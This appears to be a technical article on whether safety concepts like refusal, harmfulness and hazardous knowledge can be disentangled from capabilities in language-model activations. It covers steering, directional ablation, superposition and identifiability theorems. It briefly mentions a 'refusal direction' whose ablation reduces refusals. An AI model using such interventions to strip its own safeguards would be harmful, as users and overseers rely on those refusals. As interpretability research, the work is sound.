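# Can safety-relevant concepts be disentangled from capabilities in learned representations?

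## Concepts as directions in a model, and what it means to separate them

A large language model is a neural network trained on text. The same set of weights stores everything it learns, including grammar, chemistry and a tendency to refuse some requests. Developers often want to change one of these things and keep the rest. For example, they may want to remove a model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous while keeping its ability in ordinary biology, or to make it refuse fewer harmless requests without helping with more harmful ones. Any unintended loss from such a change is called collateral damage.

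Whether developers can avoid it depends on how the model represents the target concept and the concepts related to it. A representation is disentangled if changing one underlying factor changes only that factor's part of the representation. Two concepts are entangled if they share directions, features or weights, so that changing one changes the other.

### Activations and concept directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector, often more than a thousand numbers long, for each token. This vector is the token's activation, or representation, at that layer.

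Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which each layer adds to a running total instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write the update for layer ℓ as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. The running total h is called the residual stream. Because each layer adds its output to h, a vector that a researcher adds at layer 10 is still in the sum at layer 30. A component that the researcher removes at layer 10 may come back, because later layers can add it again.

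Much of the work on editing models is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space and that an activation's projection onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version is false because, for example, several language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version has a lot of support, including evidence for sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, but it is so loose that no counterexample could refute it. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to be about a specific model, layer, concept and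 dataset.

How a researcher defines a concept can determine how accurately a classifier detects it in a model's activations. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers trained to detect whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the same kind of classifier looked for "my piece" against "your piece", accuracy rose to 99%. The activations encoded the board, but by whose piece was on each square rather than by its color. A developer looking for "harmfulness" runs the same risk, since the model may distinguish between requests in a way that does not quite match the human category.

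The usual way to find a concept direction is to collect two groups of inputs that differ in the concept, such as harmful and harmless requests, and subtract the average activations at a chosen layer:

v = mean(h over harmful requests) − mean(h over harmless requests)

Researchers then do one of two things with it. Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

h → h + αv

Directional ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. With r as v rescaled to length one,

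h → h − (h·r)r

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) splits any activation into a component along a direction r and a remainder orthogonal to it. Ablation keeps only the remainder, so the projection onto r becomes zero for every input. Steering shifts the activation by the same amount for every input, regardless of its original projection.

Steering and ablation use the vector v in mathematically different ways. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the length of v affects steering but not ablation. Even if both operations work, this does not establish that the model has one "refusal direction" in a single sense of the phrase. Barez and colleagues also caution that a direction that increases or decreases refusal may not be the only structure in the model that does so.

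### More concepts than dimensions

A space with d dimensions holds at most d mutually perpendicular directions, and a model that writes about most of human knowledge presumably needs many more than d concepts. It therefore can't give every concept a direction perpendicular to all the others, which would guarantee that ablating one concept left the others intact, at least at the layer where the ablation happens.

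Superposition is the proposed way around the limit. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so their cosine is about 0.31, and reading one feature also picks up a little of its neighbours, which Elhage and colleagues call interference.

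The trade is worthwhile because most concepts are absent from most texts, so collisions are rare, and because the network can tolerate small errors. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features suit superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones "may require cleaner directions". Training may not provide those directions, because it rewards prediction and gives a concept no extra room merely because people find it dangerous.

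How much overlap is unavoidable? Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a classical bound. Among n unit vectors in d dimensions, with n larger than d, at least one pair must have a cosine of size

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

or more, which is close to 1/√d when n is much larger than d. For 50,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions this comes to about 0.015. In four families of open models, Liu and colleagues found that the average squared overlap did shrink roughly as 1/d. They measured the vectors that models use to score output tokens, however, and not concepts such as harmfulness in the middle layers. In their toy networks the overlaps were also uneven: frequent features came out nearly perpendicular, and rare ones shared more.

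*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calculates how many dimensions a model needs to store m concepts in superposition when at most k of them are active in any one text. If later layers can use any decoding method, about k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough. If they must recover each concept with a single dot product, about k²·log m dimensions are enough, and no arrangement needs far fewer. In both cases, for a fixed k, the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so having many concepts does not by itself force their directions to overlap much.

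Superposition is still a hypothesis about large models, as Barez and colleagues stress. Single neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts are often taken as a sign of it, but they can also arise in networks that have more neurons than they need.

### What an overlap costs

Suppose a developer wants to remove one concept, with unit direction a, and keep another, with unit direction b. The cosine between a and b is 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. If an activation h contains only the second concept, at strength one, then h = b, and the readout along b, the dot product h·b, is 1.

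Ablating direction a subtracts the activation's projection onto a, which is 0.5 even though the first concept is absent. This leaves b − 0.5a, whose readout along b is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The developer therefore loses a quarter of the signal for the concept they wanted to keep.

Steering along a by α gives b + αa, and the readout for the second concept becomes 1 + 0.5α. This is twice the concept's true strength at α = 2 and zero at α = −2.

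For a general cosine c, ablation cuts the readout from 1 to 1 − c², and steering shifts it by αc. A small overlap can therefore change the readout much more under steering than under ablation. At c = 0.015, the value from the bound above, ablation removes about 0.02% of the signal, while steering with α = 10 shifts the readout by 0.15. But 0.015 is only a lower bound on the cosine of the most-overlapping pair. Two related concepts can have a cosine of 0.5 or more, and collateral damage matters most between related concepts.

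### Three senses of "separate"

The example treats separation as a matter of angles. That is the geometric sense: two concepts are separate if their directions are perpendicular.

Older research on disentanglement mostly used a statistical definition, in which two concepts are separate if they vary independently in the data. *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives a standard test case of computer-generated scenes in which object size, object shape, object colour, wall colour, floor colour and viewing angle are six distinct factors. Text is harder to divide into independent factors. Braun notes that toxic text usually has negative sentiment, so some of the entanglement between toxicity and sentiment belongs to the concepts themselves. Wang and colleagues also describe later work that drops the assumption of independence and models the causes instead.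 In a picture of a pendulum, the position of the light and the angle of the pendulum together determine the shadow, so a representation that let the shadow vary freely would be inaccurate. Even where factors are independent, an impossibility theorem shows that they generally cannot be identified from data alone.

What a developer wants is separation in the functional sense, where one concept can change and the other stays as it was. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) calls two concepts "causally separable" if intervening on one does not affect the distribution of the other. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states a matching condition on a direction. If ℓ is the model's representation of a context, m the concept to change and z another attribute, then

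Pr(z | ℓ + α·direction of m) = Pr(z | ℓ)

In words, steering along m leaves the probability of z alone.

These senses are not equivalent. Perpendicular directions are neither necessary nor sufficient for functional separation, although Braun gives the common working rule that two features can change independently only if their directions are perpendicular.

Perpendicular directions can still interact, because the layers after the intervention are nonlinear and may mix what was separate at that point. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) examined what happens when one of two perpendicular directions is ablated. On that basis, it introduced a stricter condition, which requires that ablating one direction not change how strongly the other appears, even in later layers.

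Directions that overlap can also be functionally separate. Garg and colleagues distinguish the vector a model adds when a concept is present, called its representation vector, from the vector with which later layers read the concept, called a probe. Interference depends on the angle between one concept's probe and the other concept's representation vector, so the angle between the two representation vectors does not determine it. In the 60-degree example, later layers could read the second concept with p = (b − 0.5a)/0.75 instead of b. Then p·a = 0 and p·b = 1. Although a and b are still 60 degrees apart, ablating a now leaves the reading at exactly 1, and so does steering along a by any amount. Garg and colleagues also construct arrangements in which all the representation vectors point almost the same way and linear probes still recover every concept accurately.

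This is possible, but the closer the two directions are, the longer the probe has to be. Here p is about 15% longer than b. Garg and colleagues prove that if all representation vectors and probes have length near one, each concept's representation vector and probe must nearly coincide, and different concepts must be nearly perpendicular. Under that restriction, cosines are a fair guide to interference. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) also relate the gap between an ideal isolated intervention and its actual effect to interference between features, and propose constraining features to be almost perpendicular.

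Statistical separation is just as loosely tied to the other two. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves that whether two directions are perpendicular does not determine whether the projections onto them are statistically independent, or the reverse. For example, if every activation has length one, a projection of 1 onto one axis forces a projection of 0 onto any perpendicular axis, so the two projections are dependent. Independent features can also be given overlapping directions, as happened in the toy networks of Liu and colleagues, which learned from features that switched on and off independently. Steering along one of those directions would shift the readings of the features it overlaps with. Conversely, correlated concepts may still be functionally separate. If most of the French in a training set is about food, language and topic are correlated, but a model may still be able to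 translate a physics paragraph into French.

Another difficulty is that the angle between two directions depends on how it is measured. A change of coordinates can turn a 60-degree angle into a right angle, and at some points in a network the weights can be adjusted to match, so that every output stays the same. Yao and colleagues show that this holds for the query and key vectors inside attention, so angles measured there in a fixed way give no information about the function the model computes. The same adjustment doesn't affect the residual stream, so it is no reason to reject angles there. Another response is to choose an inner product that fits the model's function. Under a suitable one, causally separable concepts correspond to roughly perpendicular directions. Lee and colleagues caution that the theory behind this result covers only a model's last layer, whereas steering tends to work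 best in the middle layers.

### Refusing, recognising harm and knowing

"Unsafe concept" can mean several things inside a model, and the evidence for each comes from different kinds of experiment.

Refusal is a behaviour that a model either shows or does not, so researchers can easily assemble contrasting groups of prompts, compute the difference between the groups' mean activations and count refusals before and after an intervention. The best-known success of the single-direction idea is a refusal direction that tracks whether the model is about to decline.

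Recognising harm is distinct from refusing, because a model may comply with a request it represents as harmful or refuse one it represents as harmless. The first evidence of recognition usually comes from a probe that predicts harmfulness from activations. Lee and colleagues warn against reading too much into such results, since a concept can be linearly decodable without the model using it to produce its output. Only an intervention that changes the output in the expected way shows that the model uses the concept.

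Hazardous knowledge is harder to identify because it is a body of facts and procedures rather than a single quantity. A model that refuses every question about pathogens may know exactly as much as before. There is also no good reason to expect one direction to represent all of this knowledge. In the studies that Lee and colleagues review, relations whose terms often occur together in the training data, such as a country and its capital, tended to be represented linearly. Rarer ones, such as a company and its chief executive, did not, even where the model had learned them well. The relations in dangerous technical material are presumably closer to the rarer ones. Researchers who want to remove hazardous knowledge have mostly turned from activations to the weights or the training data. They judge success by whether the model fails questions on the hazardous topic but still answers questions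 on related science.

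## Why data alone cannot identify separate factors

In general, a network cannot learn to separate the factors behind its data without labels, even with unlimited data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Much of the research on disentanglement had started from the idea that a network could do this, for example that one trained on enough computer-generated scenes would represent object size and wall colour separately.

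Their theorem concerns data generated in two steps. First, the factors z = (z₁, …, z_d) take random values independently of one another. Then some process turns z into an observation x, such as an image. The learning method receives only x.

The factors are identifiable if any two models that produce the same distribution of x also agree on the factors, up to harmless changes such as reordering them or rescaling one. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a simple case where identifiability fails. A computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is zero or more. The share of heads depends only on μ/σ, so no number of tosses can distinguish a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 from a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4.

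### Two factors and a 45-degree rotation

Let z₁ be object size and z₂ wall colour, both measured on scales that give them a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Because they are independent, their joint density depends only on z₁² + z₂², so a plot of many samples is a round cloud. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

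The variables u₁ and u₂ each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so u₁ and u₂ have the same distribution as z₁ and z₂.

Suppose the true process makes an image from size and colour, x = G(z₁, z₂). A second process could start from u₁ and u₂, rotate them back and then apply G:

x = G((u₁ + u₂)/√2, (u₂ − u₁)/√2)

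The two processes produce the same images with the same frequencies, but in the second, raising u₁ by 1 raises size by 0.71 and lowers colour by 0.71. A network that learned u₁ and u₂ would fit the data perfectly, but neither of its coordinates would change size without also changing colour.

### The general theorem

Normal distributions are a special case because their cloud is round. Theorem 1 of Locatello and colleagues covers any independent factors that have a density. For d > 1 and p(z) = p(z₁)·…·p(z_d), it states that there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f, from the possible values of z onto themselves, for which

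∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every u

P(z ≤ u) = P(f(z) ≤ u) for all u

The first line means that a small change in any original factor changes every coordinate of f(z), so the two sets of factors are completely entangled. The second line means that z and f(z) have the same distribution.

The proof reshapes the factors into Gaussians, rotates them and undoes the reshaping. The map g replaces each factor by its percentile, gᵢ(v) = P(zᵢ ≤ vᵢ), which makes it uniform between 0 and 1. The map h applies the inverse of the normal distribution function to each percentile, which makes it standard normal. An orthogonal matrix A with no zero entries then mixes the coordinates, and the inverses of h and g restore the original scales:

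f(z) = g⁻¹(h⁻¹(A h(g(z))))

Since g and h act on each coordinate separately, only A mixes coordinates. By the chain rule, the derivative of fᵢ with respect to uⱼ is therefore Aᵢⱼ times non-zero factors. One family of suitable matrices is A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a unit vector with no entry equal to 0 or ±1/√2. There are infinitely many such vectors, so there are infinitely many maps.

For two factors that are uniform between 0 and 1, the point (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0) on the normal scale, (0.91, 0.91) after the 45-degree rotation, and (0.82, 0.82) back on the uniform scale. The point (0.5, 0.5) does not move. Lowering the first original factor from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore lowers both new coordinates from 0.82 to 0.5.

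A representation that is disentangled with respect to z is entangled with respect to f(z). The observations have the same distribution whether z or f(z) generated them, so a method cannot use them to choose between the two.

### An older result about mixed signals

The theorem has roots in independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from their mixtures. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard example of a party where several microphones each record a blend of several voices. When the mixing is linear and at most one voice is Gaussian, independence is enough to recover the voices, up to their order and volume. For instance, two independent uniform sources fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which a high value of one coordinate limits the other,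 so the rotated coordinates are not independent.

Nonlinear mixing removes this protection. In the early 1950s, the mathematician Georges Darmois showed how to build an independent partner for any variable. If the data contain x₁ and x₂, the new variable is

g(x₁, x₂) = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

For example, let x₁ be height and x₂ weight. The new variable is a person's weight percentile among people of the same height. Its distribution is uniform at every height, so it is independent of height. But height percentile among people of the same weight is likewise independent of weight, so we can't use independence to choose between the two pairs. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables*, call it absurd that any observed variable could count as an independent component by this standard.

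Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, generalised Darmois's construction and proved that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge this earlier work and add an explicit way to build pairs of models whose factors are completely entangled with each other. Choosing a different distribution for the factors in advance doesn't help either. Gresele and colleagues point out that Darmois's construction yields independent components even when the true sources are dependent.

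### The experiments of 2019

A particular method might still succeed on real data if its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to favour some solutions over others, happens to suit the data. To test whether existing methods had suitable biases, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets of simple images. They compared six methods, all versions of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Each method added a different penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. They tried six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds per setting, and scored the results with six metrics.

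On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. In many cases, a lucky run with a poor setting scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one.

The group also found no way to pick out the good models without labels. Quantities available during training, such as the reconstruction error, had no consistent relationship with disentanglement. Settings that had scored best on another dataset matched or beat a random choice only 59.3% of the time, and 54.9% of the time if the metric also changed. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), by the same researchers, extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets and reached the same conclusions.

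These were small networks trained on toy images, so the percentages are weak evidence about current language models. But they suggest that the theorem's ambiguity matters in practice, because with the same data and method, changing the random seed could change whether a network separated the factors.

### What restores identifiability

Every known remedy adds information about the factors or restricts how they can produce the data. The two-Gaussian example helps show why each one works.

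An auxiliary variable is something the researcher observes alongside x that changes the distribution of the factors, such as the time of a recording, the country in an international study or a class label. The factors must be independent given its value. Suppose that in one country the variance of z₁ is 4 while that of z₂ is still 1. The rotated variables u₁ and u₂ then have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 in that country, so they are not independent and the researcher can reject them.

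Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a version of the theory in which the auxiliary variable divides the data into segments. There must be more segments than factors, and the factors' distributions must vary across the segments in sufficiently different ways (formally, the matrix of changes in their parameters must have full rank). Even then, the method may recover only a function of each factor. In the simplest models it recovers the square, which loses the sign. A related approach uses time series. If each factor depends on its own past, the factors must be independent of one another across every time lag as well as at each moment, which adds many more constraints. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) still presents auxiliary variables as the way around the 1999 result.

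**Paired examples.** Two images, such as neighbouring frames of a video, may share most of their factors. If a pair differs only in z₁, both u₁ and u₂ change, so the rotated model needs two changes where the true model needs one. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) describes a result that such pairs are sufficient to identify the factors when the number of differing factors is known, even if nobody knows which ones differ, provided the remaining factors stay the same.

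If researchers know what the factors are, they can label some examples. In *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (Locatello, 2021), labels for about 0.01–0.5% of the data were enough to train and select disentangled models on seven datasets, even when the labels were imprecise. These results come from experiments on toy images and are not a guarantee.

Intervening on part of a system creates a new environment, and the identity of the environment can serve as the auxiliary variable. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a case in which one observed variable causes another, x₁ = f₁(e₁) and x₂ = f₂(x₁, e₂), with independent disturbances e₁ and e₂. Even when x₁ and x₂ are strongly correlated, a method can recover the disturbances and the direction of causation if each observation is labeled with its environment and the distributions of the disturbances differ enough between environments.

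A researcher may assume **sparsity**, meaning that each factor affects only a few of the observed variables. If size affects one set of pixels and colour affects another, u₁ affects both sets, so the assumption favours the original factors. The assumption doesn't help if every factor affects every pixel.

Factors can sometimes be identified by restricting the mixing function, which produces the observation from them. The classic example is linear mixing with non-Gaussian sources, and there are also positive results for piecewise linear functions. It is hard to find a class of functions narrow enough to exclude the false solutions but wide enough to describe real data. One natural restriction requires each factor to move the observation in a direction perpendicular to the others, by the same amount as the factor changes. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that this permits only linear functions,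 apart from a constant shift. Gresele and colleagues propose a looser condition that keeps the directions perpendicular but lets the amounts vary. It excludes Darmois's construction and other common counterexamples, but this does not prove that no others exist.

### A claimed escape and its correction

In 2021, Yixin Wang and Michael Jordan published a theorem that appeared to need none of this extra information. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* replaced independence with "independent support", which requires only that the range of possible values for one factor not depend on the values of the others. Correlated factors can satisfy it. For example, if every combination of size and colour between −1 and 1 is possible, the support is a full square, however rare some combinations are. The theorem stated that a representation with independent support is unique up to reordering the factors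 and transforming each one separately.

In *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning*, Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample based on the 1999 work. They took points spread evenly over the square and rotated each point z within a distance c of the centre by an angle a(‖z‖ − c), where ‖z‖ is the point's distance from the centre. They left all other points fixed. The angle is zero at distance c, so the map is continuous. With their values c = 0.9 and a = 3.6, a point halfway between the centre and the right-hand edge of the square turns by about 83 degrees, which nearly swaps its two coordinates.

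The points still fill the same square evenly, so both versions have independent support. But inside the circle, each new coordinate depends on both old ones. Wang and Jordan accepted the problem and added an assumption in February 2022. Ghosh and colleagues objected that the new assumption restricts how two alternative representations relate to each other. They also said it's unclear what the assumption requires of the data-generating process, or whether anyone could test it.

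### From independent factors to correlated ones

A trained network may well have learned the separate factors, since the impossibility theorem implies only that the distribution of the data did not guarantee this. Locatello and colleagues stress that the theorem also does not rule out success on data with exploitable structure. Language models are trained on a different task from these autoencoders, and other theorems address what that task determines.

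Researchers find harmfulness and refusal directions with labelled prompts, which makes their problem easier than separating factors from data alone. The theorem also assumes that factors are independent, but harm is correlated with topic, which makes the problem harder. For example, a request about explosives is more likely to be harmful than one about gardening.

Träuble and colleagues studied what models learn from unlabelled data when the underlying factors are correlated. Their example is foot length and body height. People can imagine these varying separately, but they rise together in any real sample. They proved that if a model assumes independent factors and the true factors are correlated, the model can match the data perfectly only if its representation is entangled. A disentangled model would generate tall people with tiny feet as often as tall people with large feet, which would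 not match the data. However, the proof depends on the model assuming independence, and language model training does not impose that assumption.

Träuble and colleagues studied 2,880 models trained without labels or paired examples and found clear entanglement when the correlation was strong. On one dataset, they made object size correlate with viewing angle. The entanglement score for size and angle was 0.38, compared with a median of 0.09 for the other pairs. Typically, one coordinate tracked size and angle rising together and another tracked the difference between them, much like u₂ and u₁ above. The effect was smaller on two other datasets, for example 0.17 compared with 0.13.

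Correcting the trained models with 100 labelled examples reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 reduced it only to 0.15. Training on paired examples worked better and often produced perfect disentanglement, even though the pairs preserved the correlation.

Complete labels do not solve the problem by themselves. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, worked through a case with two factors whose correlation was 0.8. Each observation xᵢ was simply the factor sᵢ plus some noise, so the disentangled solution was to read s₁ from x₁ and s₂ from x₂. Ordinary regression, with every label available, instead gave

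estimate of s₁ = 0.81x₁ + 0.14x₂

The second term is there because x₂ helps correct for the noise in x₁, as long as the factors remain correlated. The table shows how the variance explained by regression and two alternatives changed when the correlation disappeared.

| Training objective | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the labels | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Predict the labels, with independent codes | 69.8% | 65.0% |
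| Predict the labels, with conditionally independent codes | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Forcing the two codes to be independent made the result much worse. If the factors share information, independent codes can't both contain everything about their own factor. The third objective requires independence only among examples with the same value of one of the factors, and in this example it recovered the disentangled solution exactly. Applied to harm and topic, it would allow the two codes to be correlated across all requests, but among equally harmful requests the topic code could not help predict the harm code.

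The same approach helped on photographs of faces. Funke and colleagues built a training set in which most of the men smiled and most of the women did not. An ordinary classifier failed on 49% of the few men who were not smiling, while the conditional method failed on 25%. The method needs labels for both attributes, though labeling only some of the images may be enough, and someone has to decide beforehand which correlations the model should ignore.

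### What a label leaves undetermined

The usual way of finding a concept direction, subtracting one group's mean activation from another's, is exposed to correlation even without noise. Suppose a model represents harm and chemistry along perpendicular unit directions a and b. An activation contains a if the request is harmful and b if it is about chemistry, plus other components that average out. If 60% of the harmful prompts and 10% of the harmless ones are about chemistry, the difference in means is

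v = a + (0.6 − 0.1)b = a + 0.5b

v has a cosine of about 0.45 with the chemistry direction, even though every label is correct and the model keeps the two concepts perfectly separate. Ablating v would remove 20% of the chemistry signal from a harmless chemistry question, and steering by αv would shift the chemistry reading by 0.5α. Collecting more prompts in the same proportions would only give a more precise estimate of the same mixture.

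A label therefore defines a contrast between two groups, and that contrast includes every attribute whose average differs between them. These attributes may include topic, length, tone and whether the prompt asks for instructions. In this simple model, researchers can remove the chemistry term by giving both groups the same share of chemistry prompts, but they have to identify every other attribute that matters and balance it too.

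They also need examples that break the correlation. If every harmful prompt were about chemistry and no harmless one were, v would be a + b, and those two groups would not be enough to separate a from b. For hazardous biology, the examples can be harmless biology requests, which are plentiful, but not harmful requests outside biology. Comparing harmful and harmless biology prompts holds the broad topic fixed, although the resulting direction may still include narrower subjects, such as transmissibility, that the harmful prompts mention more often.

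## Which concept directions a language model determines uniquely

Learning to predict the next token constrains a network's representations more than learning from unlabelled images does. If two language models always give the same probabilities for the next token, under certain conditions their final-layer activations differ only by an invertible linear map. Such a map preserves whether a linear classifier can detect a concept, but it can change the angle between two concept directions, which researchers often use to judge whether the concepts are separate.

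### What identical predictions imply

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, consider models that compute probabilities as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x)

Here x is the text so far, y is a possible next token, f(x) is the final activation, g(y) is the vector the model stores for y, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Standard language models have this form.

To compare two models, pick a reference token y₀ and let g₀(y) = g(y) − g(y₀). Dividing the probability of y by that of y₀ cancels Z(x):

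log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x)·g₀(y)

If a second model, with functions f̃ and g̃, makes the same predictions, then f(x)·g₀(y) = f̃(x)·g̃₀(y) for every text and token.

The theorem assumes that both models use d dimensions and that the first meets a "diversity condition": its vectors f(x) span all d dimensions, and so do its vectors g₀(y). There are then d tokens whose g₀ vectors are linearly independent. Let these vectors be the columns of a matrix L, and let L̃ hold the second model's vectors for the same tokens. Since Lᵀf(x) = L̃ᵀf̃(x),

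f(x) = M f̃(x), where M = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L̃ᵀ

M is the same for every text, and it is invertible because the vectors f(x) span all d dimensions. Roeder, Metz and Kingma published this result in 2021. Marconato and colleagues extended it to models with different numbers of dimensions and to models that fail the diversity condition. When the condition fails, the linear relationship covers only the parts of f and g that affect the dot product. For example, if the token vectors occupy only two of three dimensions, the third component of f(x) has no effect on predictions, so two equivalent models can differ in that component in any way.

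The title *All or None* refers to a consequence for linear properties. Suppose a text s is followed by a question q, such as "Is this request harmful?" The model represents the question linearly if one matrix A and one vector a work for every text:

f(s followed by q) = A f(s) + a

The equation only has to hold in the directions that matter for the answer. A linear probe on f(s) can then reproduce the answer the model would give after reading the question. Marconato and colleagues prove that if one model has this property, so does every model with the same predictions, as long as the relevant directions are among those that affect predictions. The diversity condition guarantees that they are. Retraining with a different random seed would therefore not change whether a concept is linearly readable if the predictions came out the same.

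The difference between the token vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is often parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Without the diversity condition, equivalent models are guaranteed to share this parallelism only in the part of the space that affects predictions. But the parallelism appears more widely in plots of real models, so Marconato and colleagues suggest that the architecture or training algorithm may favour some equivalent models over others.

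The theorem requires the two models' predictions to match exactly, but real models' predictions match only approximately. Nielsen and Marconato (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have an arbitrarily small Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of the gap between their predictions, and still have dissimilar representations. They also observed this in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They define a stricter distance under which close predictions imply similar representations, and in their synthetic experiments wider networks had closer predictions by this measure.

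### From predictions to hidden concepts

The results so far compare one model with another and don't mention human concepts. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, add them by assuming that hidden concepts c, such as topic and tone, generate both the text so far and the next token. Each concept takes one of a finite number of values, and the concepts may cause one another in any pattern. The true probabilities are then

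p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) p(c | x), summed over all combinations c

A perfectly trained model matches these probabilities. Under further conditions, its final activation is approximately

f(x) ≈ A·[log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b

The list in brackets has one entry for each combination of concept values. The activation is therefore a linear function of the log-probabilities of these combinations given the text. Liu, Gong and colleagues use this to explain why difference vectors, linear probes and steering all tend to work, and they report consistent results on simulated data and on the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek model families.

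Besides the diversity condition for token vectors, the approximation needs three things:

- The text and the next token together almost determine the concepts.
- A single token, taken alone, says little about them.
- Given the text, changing the next token barely changes the log-probability of any combination.

The first is doubtful for some safety concepts. Liu, Gong and colleagues note that a sentence may contain no sign of the speaker's intent, and a poisoner's chemistry question can be worded exactly like a student's.

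Such a model may not recover every concept up to an invertible map. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have about a million combinations, and A compresses a list of that length into a few thousand numbers, so different lists can produce the same activation. The theorem also does not guarantee that concepts are separate. If there are only two concepts and they are independent given the text, log p(c₁, c₂ | x) is the sum of log p(c₁ | x) and log p(c₂ | x), and the activation splits into one part for each concept. But the theorem allows any angle between the two parts, and if the concepts are dependent given the text, the activation may not split at all.

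### Why a low cosine is weak evidence

Suppose a model represents two concepts as (1, 0) and (0, 1) and reads each one by taking the dot product of the activation with that concept's vector. If we apply the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) to every activation, the first direction stays at (1, 0) but the second becomes (1, 1), so their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.71.

The new model can still make the same predictions. Its probes become (1, −1) and (0, 1), and each gives 1 for its own concept and 0 for the other. Steering along the new directions has the same effects as before.

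Directional ablation does not carry over in the same way. Take an activation that contains only the second concept, and ablate the direction of the first. In the original model the activation is (0, 1), and ablating (1, 0) changes nothing. In the new model the activation is (1, 1), and ablating (1, 0) leaves (0, 1). The first concept's probe, (1, −1), now reads −1 instead of 0. The two models gave identical predictions until the same procedure made them differ. A developer can avoid this by using the probe w to decide how much of the direction a to remove, with w scaled so that w·a = 1:

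h → h − (h·w)a

This leaves the activation unchanged in both models.

Yao and colleagues give the general rule that rotations and uniform rescaling preserve the cosine between difference vectors, but other linear maps can change it. Even adding the same constant to every activation can change the cosine between raw activations. Computing a difference in means doesn't require an inner product, and neither does claiming that a concept has a direction, but citing a cosine as evidence does.

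A low cosine between the directions for refusal and harmfulness is therefore weak evidence that a developer can change one without the other, unless there is a reason to use the ordinary dot product. The angles in a trained model may still be meaningful, because the theorem treats f and g as arbitrary functions, and a particular architecture may be unable to implement every transformed version. But the model's predictions alone are not enough to determine which angles are right.

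Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, introduced the inner product under which causally separable concepts have perpendicular directions. A poster on the work, *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Geometry of LLMs*, calls it the "causal inner product". To estimate it, Park and colleagues assume that when a token is drawn at random from the vocabulary, its values for two causally separable concepts are independent. Their estimate uses the covariance matrix of the token vectors:

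⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(g)⁻¹ v

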